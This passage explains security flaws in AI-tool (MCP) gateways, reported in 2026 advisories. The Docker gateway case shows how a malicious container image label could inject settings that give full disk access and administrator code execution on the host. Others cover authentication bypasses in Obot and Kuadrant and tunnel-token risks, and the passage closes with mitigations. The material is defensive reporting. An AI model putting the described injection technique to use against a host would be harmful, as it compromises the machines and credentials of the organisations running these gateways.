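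GCVE's *GHSA-V2X6-WWFW-R2RQ* (2026) rates the flaw moderate and confirms that it affects only this feature. Tenable's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026) scores it 6.5. Guan reports that the same research found similar problems in three other gateways, including LiteLLM, so the mistake seems easy to make when translating between protocols.

Docker's flaw was worse for the machine running the gateway because it broke the isolation of the servers' containers. A server's image carries a label with information such as the server's description. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50746 · Go · Github.Com/Docker/Mcp-Gateway* (2026), the gateway also accepted container settings from this label and copied them into the command that started the container. An attacker who wrote the label could give the container access to the machine's entire disk and run code on the machine with full administrator rights.

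GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026) lists versions 0.21.0 and later as affected, until the fix in 0.42.2. It gives a severity score of 8.6, while Positive Technologies gives 8.7 under a newer version of the scoring system. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) adds that the victim has to refer to the malicious image. This requirement is modest because the program is designed to start other people's servers. The attack happens as the container starts, before the gateway has received a tool list to inspect.

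Two of GitLab's advisories, both from May 2026, describe serious flaws in other gateways. In Obot, any logged-in user who knew a server's ID could use that server without permission (*GHSA-vw82-7fv8-r6gp*, 2026). In Kuadrant's gateway, a caller could skip the login check with a shared key, which by default was a fixed string in the published source code (*GHSA-g53w-w6mj-hrpp*, 2026). A company that installs a gateway has to be ready to update it quickly, though these flaws don't show that gateways are worse than other young software.

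The tunnels add their own credentials. Anthropic warns that an attacker who has a company's tunnel token and one of its private keys could impersonate the company's proxy and read requests, including the login tokens in them.

A company can limit the damage by keeping fewer credentials on the gateway. Where a service supports it, the gateway can pass on each employee's short-lived login instead of storing one powerful key for everyone. The company can also put its most sensitive servers behind a separate gateway and start unfamiliar containers on a machine that holds no credentials. In the Docker case, the attacker would still have taken over that machine but wouldn't have found the other servers' keys on it.
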